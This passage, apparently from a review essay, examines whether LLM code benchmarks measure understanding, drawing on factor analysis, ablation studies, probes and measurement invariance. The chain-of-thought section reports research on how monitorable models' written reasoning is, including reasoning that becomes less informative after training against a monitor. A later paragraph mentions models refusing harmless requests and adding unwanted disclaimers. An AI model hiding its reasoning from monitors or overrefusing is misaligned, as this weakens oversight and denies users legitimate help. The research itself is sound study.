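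|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 16.5 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 19.3 |
| 14 billion | 27.8 | 14.5 | 19.7 | 31.6 |
| 32 billion | 37.0 | 22.1 | 23.9 | 36.6 |

All four scores rise with size, so any two of these tests rank the three versions identically, whatever else they measure.

A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores would agree among models of the same size. If x and y are the scores and z is a measure of size, then

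r(xy, holding z constant) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

Suppose locating and understanding scores correlate at .85, and each correlates at .90 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The partial correlation, controlling for model size, is then (.85 − .90 × .90) / √[(1 − .90²)(1 − .90²)] = .04/.19, or about .21. Among models of equal size, locating scores would therefore account for only about 4 percent of the variance in understanding scores.

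The partial correlation depends heavily on how well the researcher measures model size. If each score correlated .85 with size instead of .90, the partial correlation would be .46, and if each correlated .92, it would be .02. A few dozen models are too few to estimate the correlations precisely enough to distinguish these cases. Many developers of commercial models also keep their parameter counts secret.

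The partial correlation is not always the right one to use. A buyer choosing between models of very different sizes can use the .85 correlation for prediction, whatever causes it. Holding size constant also removes any real improvement in understanding that size brings. The partial correlation matters for the narrower claim that scores on the locating test carry information about understanding beyond what model size provides.

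In actual benchmark data, model size seems to explain some of the correlation between scores, but not most of it. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) correlated the scores of 4,395 models on 19 short tests. The average correlation was .64, and it fell to .48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that the number of parameters could predict.

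### Models as a sample

A psychologist who tests 200 people usually wants to draw conclusions about a larger population, and each person provides mostly separate evidence. Neither point applies well to language models. Developers often train several models on the same data, release the same model in different sizes, and build new models from older ones. For example, every model in Xiao and colleagues' table of scores is either a version of Qwen or a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

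Related models make a sample look larger than it is. If 30 independent models gave a correlation of .85, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about .71 to .93. If the 30 models instead came from five families, and the models within each family were nearly identical, the sample would contain little more information than five models, for which the interval runs from about −.13 to .99.

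Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families. They repeatedly drew families at random, with replacement, from the 31 in the study and recalculated the correlations each time. A correlation that depends on a few families varies widely between draws, which widens its confidence interval. This method gives a more realistic interval, but it cannot make the available families representative of all language models.

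It is not clear what population the tested models could represent. Kearns points out that companies may release only models that did well in internal tests, so the weaker ones never reach a public leaderboard. Models also change much faster than people do, and a correlation among last year's models may not hold among this year's. To check this, Desai and colleagues analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately, and reached the same broad conclusions for both groups.

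### Factor models of benchmark scores

Researchers can also analyse all the correlations together with a latent factor model, the kind of model behind Guthrie and Kirsch's separation of locating from comprehension. It assumes that

x = Lf + e

For one language model, x is the list of its benchmark scores, measured from the average, and f is a shorter list of unobserved factors, such as locating and understanding. L is a table of loadings, which give the effect of each factor on each score, and e contains whatever is specific to each benchmark, including luck. With the four code tests, one line of the equation might be

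natural locating score = .8 × locating + .1 × understanding + error

High loadings for both locating tests on the locating factor would be convergent evidence, and low loadings for the understanding tests on that factor would be discriminant evidence. In an exploratory analysis, the researcher estimates all the loadings and then decides what each factor means. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which loadings should be zero and checks whether the data fit that pattern.

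Kearns describes two earlier attempts to find such factors in language models. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues ran an exploratory analysis of 29 models on a broad set of language tasks. They found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The fit was poor by the usual standards of social science, as they had expected with so few models. The comprehension factor correlated .70 with the logarithm of model size.

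In 2024, Ilić and Gignac used a larger sample of 591 models, left after they removed redundant ones from an initial 3,862 from a public leaderboard. They tried to sort the tests into categories from research on human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. A statistical model with two factors did fit. One factor influenced every test and accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance in the scores. They compared it to general intelligence in people and called it "Artificial General Ability".

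The two studies found different numbers of factors, but they used different tests and models. In both, most tests correlated with each other. The average correlation was .56 in the first study and .73 in the second. Neither study provides good evidence that abilities psychologists distinguish in people are also separate in language models.

### Separating size from ability

Kearns suspected that the general factor was mostly size under another name. The structured capabilities model, which Kearns proposed to correct this, keeps the equation above but lets size influence the factors:

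f = w log(n) + u

Here n is the number of parameters, w is the effect of size on each ability, and u is the part of each ability that size does not explain. Two models of the same size can therefore differ in ability, and size can improve one ability more than another.

The data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested openly available models under the same conditions. Kearns used 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, on subjects such as logical deduction, sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. Model size alone explained between 12 and 52 percent of the variance in these scores.

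Kearns also transformed the scores, because accuracy usually rises with size in an S-shaped curve. The transformation corrects for guessing and gives an improvement near the top more weight than an equal one in the middle. Without the correction for guessing, going from 90 to 95 percent would count almost four times as much as going from 50 to 55. The table compares three of the resulting models, and a lower fit error is better.

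| Model | Variance shared by the tests: largest factor (%) | Second-largest factor (%) | Fit error (RMSEA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, without size | 72 | 16 | .088 |
| Transformed scores, without size | 41 | 37 | .062 |
| Transformed scores, with size | 41 | 36 | .068 |

Kearns concludes that including size shows the dominant factor to be illusory. But the factor had already split in two when Kearns transformed the scores, before adding size to the model, and adding size hardly changed the shares. The original dominant factor may have come partly from fitting straight lines to curved data.

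The number of parameters explained 47 percent of the variance in Kearns's dominant factor and only 25 percent in Ilić and Gignac's. More than half of the variance in each factor must have come from something else, perhaps better training data or greater skill at following instructions. After Kearns removed the effect of model size, the average correlation was still .48, which supports the same conclusion.

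Including size improved two standard measures that balance a statistical model's fit against its complexity, but the absolute fit became slightly worse. Kearns therefore also tested how well the statistical model predicted scores. For each of the 19 tests, Kearns estimated the language models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80 percent of scores on the remaining test to learn how those abilities related to it, and tried to predict the highest 20 percent.

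The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model and 1.47 for a rival method that summarises the scores without allowing for measurement error. Using size alone gave 3.56. The structured model had a lower error than the rival method on 12 of the 19 tests, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .637). About 70 percent of the gap in average error between the two came from a single test, on the order of events. Without that test, the averages would be .89 for the structured model and .99 for the rival method.

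The finding that size alone predicts poorly is more secure, and it suggests that benchmark scores contain useful information about abilities that size does not capture, though it is less clear what those abilities are. Kearns's analysis was exploratory, so the descriptions of the factors came after the results. All the questions were multiple-choice, and none involved a long input or a software project. Kearns also kept nearly all the models on the leaderboard, including any closely related ones, so the evidence is weaker than a sample of 4,395 suggests.

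A researcher could avoid some of these problems when filling in the matrix for code. Choosing models of similar size from unrelated families would limit the effects of size and shared training. The tests would have to be hard enough that no model scored near 100 percent, and within each method, the locating and understanding tests would need the same scoring format. The number of models would still be a problem. In the invented matrix, the two locating tests correlate at .65 and the two synthetic tests at .40. With 30 independent models, the confidence intervals would run from about .38 to .82 for the first correlation and from about .05 to .66 for the second, so even 30 families might not be enough to show that the construct matters more than the method. Desai and colleagues' 53 models came from only 31 families.

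## Evidence of how a model reaches its answer

Two models can get the same RepoQA score even if one works out what the functions do and the other matches words. Researchers cannot distinguish these models using correlations between scores, which concern what Embretson called nomothetic span (how test scores relate to other measures) rather than construct representation (the processes that produce the answers). They need response-process evidence to distinguish them.

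In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) warns that a language model may not answer test questions by the process we assume when we interpret its score. For example, a model may agree that it feels anxious in social situations because those words tend to occur together in text, and Lin attributes such answers to next-token prediction. The objection is stronger for anxiety than for code. Training a model to predict the next token does not determine how it arrives at its prediction, and to predict the output of a SemTrace function reliably, it has to find the right lines and do the arithmetic. Psychologists usually study such processes in people in three ways, each of which has a rough counterpart for models.

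### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud study, a programmer says whatever comes to mind while reading code. If she says that a loop skips expired logins, the researcher has some evidence that she followed the loop. A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, works more like scratch paper than a think-aloud transcript, although it looks like one. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only limited computation in one step, so it writes down an intermediate result and feeds it back in as input.

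In the output-prediction tests by Chen, Bucur and colleagues, gpt-5.6-sol got about three times as many answers right with high reasoning as with minimal reasoning. On hard problems, the reasoning a model writes out must therefore help it reach the right answer.

A model may not need to write out its reasoning on easier problems. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, prevented 14 models from writing any reasoning before their answers. GPT-5.5 was right half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. A good programmer needs about a minute for a CRUXEval question, so a model like GPT-5.5 could probably answer many of them without writing anything first. Any steps it does write may explain an answer it would have given anyway.

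Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, they measured how well OpenAI's models reason without written steps and how far the models can control what they write in their reasoning, though they call both measures imperfect. Models with lower perplexity, which predict text better, reasoned better without written steps. Some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the written reasoning.

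Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Faithfulness is hard to measure directly, so in *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well a reader of the reasoning can detect particular facts about a model's behaviour. In one type of test, they changed the task and checked whether the reasoning revealed that the change had affected the answer. They found that most models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable.

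In code tests, a model's written reasoning is better evidence that it used a shortcut than that it didn't. GPT-5.2 wrote that a parameter might have been added around Django 4.1, which gave OpenAI good evidence that the model had memorized details of the project's history. If it had written only a sensible analysis of the bug, it might still have relied on the same memory.

How much a model's reasoning reveals also depends on training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an experiment on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, in one case because of training against a monitor. Rewarding reasoning that carried more information about the model's own output then improved monitorability in all three. Researchers who have checked one model's reasoning therefore cannot assume that the next version's is equally informative. Informative reasoning may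 also be unfaithful, since a text can predict an answer well without describing how the model reached it.

### Eye movements

An eye tracker shows which lines a programmer looks at, and in what order. If her gaze moves from a function call to the function's definition, she is probably tracing the dependency. A model's closest equivalent to gaze is attention. For every token, the model runs many small components called attention heads. Each head spreads a fixed amount of weight over the tokens so far and takes in information from them according to their weights.

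A person looks at one place at a time, but even a small model can have about a thousand attention heads, all attending to different places. Many of them put most of their weight on the first token of the input, regardless of what that token is. A head can also attend strongly to a token without affecting the answer much. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) measured both where heads attend and how much they contribute to copying. In Llama 2 7B, the correlation between the two was .63 for copying single tokens and .44 for copying whole words. Attention therefore accounted for about 40 percent of the variance in heads' contributions to copying tokens and 19 percent for words.

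It is also unclear what a head picks up from the token it attends to, because a token's internal representation includes information from earlier tokens. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) tried to read from a model's internal state what a variable does in a program, such as adding up a total. From the state at the variable's name, they could distinguish the original code from a version edited to remove this behaviour only 50 to 59 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50. From the state at the end of the statement, they could do it 79 to 92 percent of the time. A head that attends to the end of a line may therefore be picking up what a variable at the start of that line does, which a map of the model's attention would not show.

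### Response times

A person who takes longer over an item has usually done more work on it, so response times can show whether an extra step in a puzzle takes extra effort. A model's speed depends mostly on its hardware and on how much text it writes, so the number of reasoning tokens is a better counterpart to human response time. Ward and colleagues used it as one of their two measures of difficulty. They had OpenAI's o3-mini attempt each question eight times and took the smallest number of reasoning tokens in a successful attempt. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 answered half of the questions correctly at a difficulty of about 1,500 o3-mini tokens, so an answer with no reasoning tokens can involve as much work as one with 1,500.

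Token counts are especially misleading in comparisons between architectures. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a model that runs its middle layers three times for every token, so it can reach answers in fewer tokens. Counts can also change for the same problem, as *Reasoning Shift* showed by putting Shakespeare's plays before mathematics problems.

Reasoning-token counts could still be useful within one model. If a model traces a SemTrace function line by line, its reasoning should get longer as researchers add lines to the function. If its reasoning also gets longer when they add unrelated functions, the model is probably using some of those tokens to search.

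### Replaying an item and changing one thing

Researchers who control a model, its software and its hardware can also rerun it from exactly the same state, which is impossible with people because they remember their first attempt at an item. They can then change one detail of the input and attribute any difference in the answer to that detail. Experiments that delete lines from a function rely on this logic.

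Such edits sometimes show that a model's answers depend on something the test was not meant to measure. Lin describes an experiment on moral dilemmas in which Oh and Demberg changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", which reversed many of the models' preferences. A researcher who had used only one set of labels could have mistaken an effect of formatting for a moral view.

Researchers can also switch off parts of a model and see which abilities it loses, a method called ablation. Unlike a brain injury, the nearest equivalent in people, ablation can be assigned at random and reversed. It requires access to a model's internal workings, so most published experiments use small models that anyone can download. Ablation can also do general damage, because the rest of the network receives signals unlike those it received in training. Researchers therefore switch off the same number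 of randomly chosen parts for comparison.

### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used ablation to study how models pass needle tests. They first gave each model about 600 needle trials, with needles that it could not have known from training. Whenever the model wrote a token of its answer, they checked which input token each head attended to most. If that token was in the needle and was the same as the one the model was writing, they counted it as copied by that head. A head's retrieval score is then

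retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied ÷ all tokens in the needle

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues called heads with an average score above 0.1 retrieval heads. They found retrieval heads in all four model families they studied, including Llama 2 and Mistral, but only about 3 to 6 percent of the heads in each model qualified.

Switching off the 50 strongest retrieval heads, about 5 percent of the total, brought every model's needle-in-a-haystack score below 50 out of 100. Switching off 50 random heads had a much smaller effect. With some of its retrieval heads off, a model's answer might include the sandwich in San Francisco but omit Dolores Park, the place to eat it. With all of them off, the answer was the Golden Gate Bridge, which fit a question about things to do in San Francisco but did not come from the document.

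Wu and colleagues then tested Mistral 7B's reasoning with questions on general knowledge, linked facts and school mathematics. Switching off retrieval heads made little difference when the model answered directly, but it significantly lowered scores when the model wrote out its reasoning first. The drop was up to 50 percent, according to *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026). The model's errors typically came from overlooking important information in the question. Wu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning depends on these heads because each step refers back to the question and to earlier steps, while direct answers come mostly from knowledge stored elsewhere in the model.

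The contrast may be partly an artefact. Small models of that period solved few mathematics problems without writing out the steps, so their scores for direct answers had little room to fall. The drop in scores for written reasoning doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that the ability to copy from the input is useful well beyond needle tests and that a model without it would also be worse at working through code in writing.

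### Copying words and copying meanings

Wu and colleagues looked only for heads that copy exact tokens. Feucht and colleagues looked for a second kind, which copies whole words as units of meaning. Suppose a text contains "waxwing", which the model reads as the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and the model is about to write the word again. A head that copies single tokens makes "w" more likely as the next token. If a head makes "ax" more likely as the second token before the model has written "w", it is probably copying the whole word.

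Researchers ranked the attention heads of Llama 2 7B separately for each of the two kinds of copying and found little overlap between the rankings. They then switched off the top heads in each ranking while the model worked through lists of words.

| Task | Token-copying heads off | Word-copying heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Fails | Little effect |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |
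| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Little effect | Accuracy falls |

Each ablation harmed a task the model could still do after the other, so the two routes must be at least partly separate. Damage from only one ablation would have been weaker evidence, because the affected task might simply have been harder. The results were similar in two other models and less clear in a fourth, Pythia 6.9B.

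The word-copying heads seem to carry a word's meaning rather than its spelling. Feucht and colleagues took these heads' output while the model translated "child" from Spanish into Italian, and inserted it while the model translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child".

In one example, they asked Llama 3 8B to copy a short Python loop that collects every second item in a list. With 32 token-copying heads turned off, the model instead produced a list comprehension, a more compact way of writing the same thing. This keeps the meaning of the code but not its wording, and RepoQA would mark it wrong because the passing BLEU score is 0.8. In its usual form, the comprehension has 24 names and symbols, compared with 31 in the loop, and BLEU's penalty for short outputs alone would keep its score below 0.75.

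A single example cannot show how often this happens. The table shows that a model can copy ordinary English words by either route, so a correct answer to an English needle test does not reveal which route the model used.

### What a model represents about code

Matching "sign-ins" with "logins" requires only knowledge of synonyms, but following code also requires knowing what its variables do. Vasson and colleagues studied this using variable roles, a classification from research on human programmers. It includes roles such as "gatherer", a variable that accumulates values, and "most-wanted holder", one that keeps the best value found so far. They labelled variables in 126,926 files and trained simple statistical models, called probes, to predict a variable's role from a language model's internal state.

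The probes identified variables' roles well in all five models, and did almost as well when the variables had neutral names. When Vasson and colleagues edited the code so that a variable lost its role, the probes scored the original higher than the edited version 81 to 88 percent of the time. A baseline that used only the surface text of the code did so 75 percent of the time, so the models' internal states contain some information about the code's behaviour that is hard to get from its wording. But the probes were poor at judging a single version on its own, and still assigned the old role to more than two thirds of the edited variables.

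A probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model may not use it. To test whether models use information about variables' roles, Vasson and colleagues pushed the models' internal states towards a particular role while the models wrote programs. This often changed a variable's role but also often broke the program. The share of role changes that left the program working was not clearly higher than with random pushes. Their evidence that models represent what variables do is therefore much stronger than their evidence that models use those representations.

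### Does a copying mechanism make it a copying test?

The ablation of retrieval heads shows that models need these heads to pass needle tests. It does not show that the tests measure only copying, because any test that asks for text from the input will depend on copying, even when choosing the right text takes a great deal of understanding.

Wu and colleagues' method also favours heads that copy text over heads that help choose an answer. A head counts only if it attends to the same token that the model is writing. A head that helped the model decide, before writing anything, which function fits a description could have a retrieval score of zero. Using a different criterion, *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) identified heads that direct a model's attention to relevant parts of the input. In Llama 3.2 3B, only 5 of the top 20 such heads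 were also among the top 20 retrieval heads.

Even the choice of what to copy can involve more than matching words. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) compared a model's copying heads with a rule that finds the earlier passage whose wording best matches the most recent tokens. The rule and the heads picked the same source only about half the time. In about a tenth of cases, the heads were right and had picked a different source from the rule. That source usually had no matching token just before it, so the heads must have used some other information, though not necessarily the meaning of the text.

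There is better evidence that Kamradt's original test involves little understanding, since agents could pass it with a word search. Retrieval heads explain how a model copies the answer once it has found the sentence. RepoQA differs in that it describes a function without naming it, and nobody has published an ablation that shows how models choose among its functions.

Such an experiment could use the invented functions that keep valid and expired logins, renamed `f1` and `f2`. The model would say whether the first or second function fits the description, so it would not have to copy any code. The researcher would then swap the two comparison signs, which reverses the correct answer. If the model's answer changed too, the researcher could insert the output of individual attention heads from the first run into the second and see which ones restore the original answer. Those heads would carry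 information about the comparison. Finally, the researcher would switch them off and run the model on ordinary RepoQA items, which keep their original names. If scores fell more than they do when random heads are switched off, the model would be using what the code does to choose a function. If scores stayed the same, the names and comments were probably enough, although other heads might have compensated.

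## Validation methods that depend on the test-taker being human

When psychologists validate a test on people, their evidence supports an interpretation of people's scores. A language model can take the same test, but the evidence may not apply to its score.

### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if test-takers with equal ability have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a formal definition that Meredith published in 1993:

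F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ is the construct, y is a particular level of it, and g is a group. F gives the probability of scoring at or below each value. The equation means that if you know a test-taker's ability, also knowing their group doesn't help you predict their score. Two groups can still have different average scores, as long as the whole difference comes from ability.

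Programmers often misread the comma in the C++ line `b = (a += 1, a);`, which adds 1 to `a` and then assigns the new value to `b`. Suppose a group of programmers and a group of models both get 70 percent of the other questions on a test right, but 40 percent of the programmers and 95 percent of the models get a question about this line right. If the other questions measure ability fairly, the comma question is not invariant. A test full of such questions would make models look better at understanding code than equally able programmers.

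These percentages are invented, but van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor found a similar result in a small pilot study, *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026). They asked three models to predict the output of C++ code containing patterns known to confuse programmers, and of clearer code that does the same thing. The comma pattern made no difference to any of the models, but numbers in base 8 did make a difference. C++ reads `013` as 11 because a leading zero marks base 8. ChatGPT got all five predictions right with ordinary numbers, but only two of five with base 8. Five samples per pattern are too few to be conclusive, and no programmers took the same test.

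There is also evidence that similar code confuses people and models. According to van de Wetering and colleagues, *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) found that models assign the lowest probability to the next token in the same places where programmers show physical signs of confusion. The two findings are compatible, since a model can assign a comma a low probability and still interpret it correctly.

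*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) summarises the three steps researchers usually follow to test for invariance. They check whether the groups' answers have the same factors, then whether each item has the same loading across groups, and finally whether it has the same intercept, the expected score at a fixed level of the construct. The comma question would fail the last step, and it would also fail the second if answering correctly depended on understanding for programmers but on something else for models.

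### Personality questionnaires

Most of the evidence that invariance fails comes from questionnaires. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard personality test 100 times and compared the results with those of 470 people. One item, meant to measure open-mindedness, is about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. Its loading on that trait was .60 in people and .25 in GPT-4, so open-mindedness explained about 36 percent of the variance in people's answers and 6 percent in GPT-4's. In GPT-4, the item loaded about as strongly on neuroticism (.24).

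This comparison treats 100 runs of one model as if they were 100 people. Differences between runs come from random sampling, so there is little reason to expect them to be structured like differences between people. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) avoided this problem in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* by counting each of 56 models as one test-taker.

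They relied on the fact that personality tests word some items in opposite directions. Agreeing with "I worry about things", a forward-keyed item, indicates neuroticism, while agreeing with "I keep my cool", a reverse-keyed item, indicates the lack of it. On a scale from 1 to 5, a worrier might answer 4 to the first and 2 to the second. Someone who tends to agree with everything might answer 4 to both. Meyer and colleagues separate the two tendencies with a pair of formulas, in which F is a test-taker's average answer to forward-keyed items and R the average answer to reverse-keyed ones:

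trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

The worrier has a trait score of 4 and a bias of 0. The person who agrees with everything has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1.

If test-takers differ mainly in the trait, F and R should correlate negatively. The correlations for five personality traits ran from −.69 to −.82 in 20,993 people and from +.61 to +.81 in the 56 models. Meyer and colleagues calculate that bias accounts for 81 to 90 percent of the stable differences between models and 9 to 16 percent of those between people. Excluding the five models that gave the same answer to every item did not change the sign of any correlation.

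A positive correlation could also arise if models had real but nearly identical personalities, perhaps because developers train them all to be helpful assistants. In that case they should all score high on agreeableness, but Meyer and colleagues found that they scored near the midpoint of every trait. The bias was weaker in the ten commercial models, though ten are too few for firm conclusions.

Studies like this are easy to get wrong. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) corrects an earlier audit in which people's answers to reverse-keyed items had already been flipped for scoring but models' answers had not. The audit reported that gpt-5.4-mini shifted towards agreement by 1.29, on an index that also rose when a model simply followed the content of the items. With corrected scoring and a different measure of agreement, the shift was 0.21 standard deviations.

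Models can also reproduce the structure of human answers when asked to predict them. Hsu, Chou and Chen, in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, gave 14 models 272 people's answers to one questionnaire and had the models predict the same people's answers to six others. The predictions showed the same pattern of correlations between questionnaires as the human data, but the correlations were stronger. The models had evidently learned how human traits go together, but this does not mean they have those traits themselves.

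### Why consistent answers can mislead

Psychologists often report a test's internal consistency as Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items and with how strongly they correlate. For k items with similar variances and an average correlation of r,

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Meyer and colleagues found an average correlation of .61 in models on questionnaires and tasks with few or no reverse-keyed items. Ten items with that average correlation have an alpha of .94, which most psychologists would consider excellent. But without reverse-keyed items, a model that agrees with everything scores high on every item, and one that disagrees with everything scores low on every item, so the items correlate whatever they ask about.

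Meyer and colleagues compared 29 instruments, 24 of which measured attitudes to risk. The models' answers were less consistent on instruments with more balanced keying, with a correlation of −.95, and consistency fell to about zero on fully balanced instruments. In people the correlation was only −.41, and their answers to balanced instruments remained consistent. The same thing happened when models chose between lotteries instead of rating statements, because some models chose options by their label or position rather than their contents.

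A code benchmark whose items all reward word matching would also look consistent, but researchers could balance it in a similar way. The right function would share the most words with the description in half the items, and a wrong function would in the other half. A model that only matches words would get the first half right and the second half wrong, scoring 50 percent overall, while a model that follows the code could get both halves right. The gap between the scores on the two halves would measure how much a model relies on wording, as the bias formula does for agreement.

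### Questionnaires and behaviour

A questionnaire may fail to predict what a model does even when its scores correlate with other measures as theory suggests they should. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Sexism and racism scores correlated at .47, and scores for concern about fairness correlated at −.37 with hostile sexism, both roughly as in people.

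Jung and colleagues then gave the models tasks in which these attitudes might show, such as writing reference letters for men and women or recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white home-seekers. Questionnaire scores had weak positive or negative correlations with behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and generosity, which can hurt a candidate's chances. The researchers suggest that a blunt question about women may trigger a model's safety training when a request for a letter does not.

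With 17 models, the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of .47 runs from about 0 to .78, and one task per attitude is a narrow sample of behaviour. Still, the result illustrates Campbell and Fiske's worry about shared methods, because tests in the same format agreed with each other but not with behaviour. Two code benchmarks could likewise agree without either predicting correct repairs.

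### Tests with right and wrong answers

These results do not transfer directly to tests of ability. A model that gives the same answer to every CRUXEval question gets nearly all of them wrong, so a habit of agreeing cannot produce a high score. Multiple-choice tests are more vulnerable to response habits. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which LLaMA-30B chose option A 34.6 percent of the time and option D 15.8 percent on a balanced set of questions. For that model, a question is easier if its answer is A. LongCodeBench's questions about repositories could have this problem, but shuffling the options would reveal it.

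Sühr and colleagues cite evidence that models do better when the correct answer is a common string of text, which can also make an ability test lose invariance. In an output-prediction test, a model might find `[1, 2, 3]` easier to predict than `[7, 2, 9]` even if the two programs are equally complicated, while a programmer working through the code would not.

Education researchers hope to try out exam questions on models instead of pupils, so they have directly compared how difficult questions are for people and models. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models often preserve much of the human order of difficulty, though how much varies widely between subjects and tests. They are worse at reproducing absolute difficulty. In one case, the typical error was 1.90 on questions whose difficulties ran from −2 to 2. If the difficulties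 were evenly spread, rating every question as average in difficulty would have given an error of about 1.2.

Invariance can also fail when only models take the test. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 models the same 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages. They estimated each problem's difficulty with a standard formula, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability θ minus the problem's difficulty b:

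P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The problems' difficulty rankings correlated at .72 between German and Russian but only .19 between French and Telugu. Some problems kept nearly the same rank in every language, while others moved across almost the whole range. Poor translations may have caused part of this variation by changing the problems. A researcher who translates a code benchmark from Python to Rust should expect some similar changes in difficulty ranking.

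Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of problems with the most stable ranks as anchors, which put the languages on a common scale and let them look for problems that had shifted. Researchers comparing programmers with models would also need anchors, and choosing them involves an assumption that the researchers cannot test with the scores alone. If every question were easier for models by the same amount, for reasons unrelated to understanding, the models would just appear more able.

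How much invariance between people and models matters depends on the claim. Saying that a model understands code better than most programmers requires it, as does assuming that a score means the same thing in a model as in a person. Saying that a model predicts 85 percent of a benchmark's outputs does not. Ranking models by their understanding requires invariance between models, which fails if, for example, one of them saw the repository in training.

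### Tests made for AI

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop principled tests for AI instead. They compare current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. They want researchers to find the dimensions along which models actually differ, and to calibrate new tests on a defined population of models.

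In a codebase, such a dimension might be how stable a model's predictions about a program are when someone renames its variables. A researcher could check whether models with stable predictions also make better repairs. This procedure doesn't assume that models read code as people do, but it does require a population of models to calibrate the test on, and Sühr and colleagues admit that nobody has settled what that population is.

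Replacing human constructs with ones made for models isn't enough to make a test valid. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* describes a questionnaire about habits that human inventories don't cover, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers. Its five scales had alphas of at least .93, but the models' self-reports had an average correlation of only .09 with 151 people's ratings of their behaviour. Even self-reported wordiness correlated only .12 with the number of words a model wrote. The weakness is probably self-report, so the result is weak evidence against code tests, in which models have to perform tasks.

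The new constructs also leave open whether a model understands code. A company can use a score for stability under renaming to judge whether a model understands its codebase only if stability is part of understanding. Sühr and colleagues accept this and hold that a claim about a trait with a clear human counterpart has to make sense within the nomological network established for people.

### Starting from the human network

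Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, would begin with that human network. People will interpret a word like "reasoning" as they do when talking about each other, so researchers should start from the human meaning and revise the network if models turn out to differ. Freiesleben's example is a theory of human intelligence in which reasoning is related to working memory. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task in the network, check that each benchmark predicts what it should, and then test whether the scores correlate as the theory implies.

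Freiesleben rejects Borsboom's causal account for now because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving as if it did. Research on models' internal workings has mostly explained narrow behaviours, such as addition. If researchers refused to speak of capabilities until someone found their causes, they would also lose a useful way to predict what models will do. Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane explain how to justify an inference from a score but give little help in deciding what the construct is. Their approach could become more useful once researchers have better theories of models' capabilities and turn to the legal and ethical consequences of scores.

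The case against realism is weaker for small parts of code understanding than for reasoning in general. Experiments can test whether a model represents a variable as a running total and whether that representation affects its output, although the evidence that models use such representations is still limited.

To test the claim that a model understands a codebase, Freiesleben's method would start with what researchers know about programmers. For example, programmers who trace how data flows through a program modify it more successfully, so a model that understands a repository should also be better at changing it. GPT-4.1's results in LongCodeBench conflict with this prediction, because it answered questions about repositories well but repaired almost nothing in them. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first. That seems right here, since the strict patch format probably caused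 some of the failures.

The network of known relations between measures of human ability is much less developed for code comprehension than for intelligence, since the few studies comparing measures of code comprehension mostly found no correlation. A researcher who starts from human evidence therefore has a reasonable list of tasks but few established relations between them. Freiesleben points out that it is easy to give one model many tests, which would help fill in the network, but the models remain few and closely related.

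### Matching the evidence to the claim

Lin approaches the dispute by starting with the claims people make. The framework combines psychometrics, which studies what a score means, with causal inference, which is used to test whether an experiment supports its conclusion. A study can fail on either count. A benchmark may measure word matching, or a researcher may credit a prompt with an improvement that came from an unannounced update to the model.

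Lin distinguishes four uses of models in psychology, each requiring more evidence than the one before. The table applies them to a codebase.

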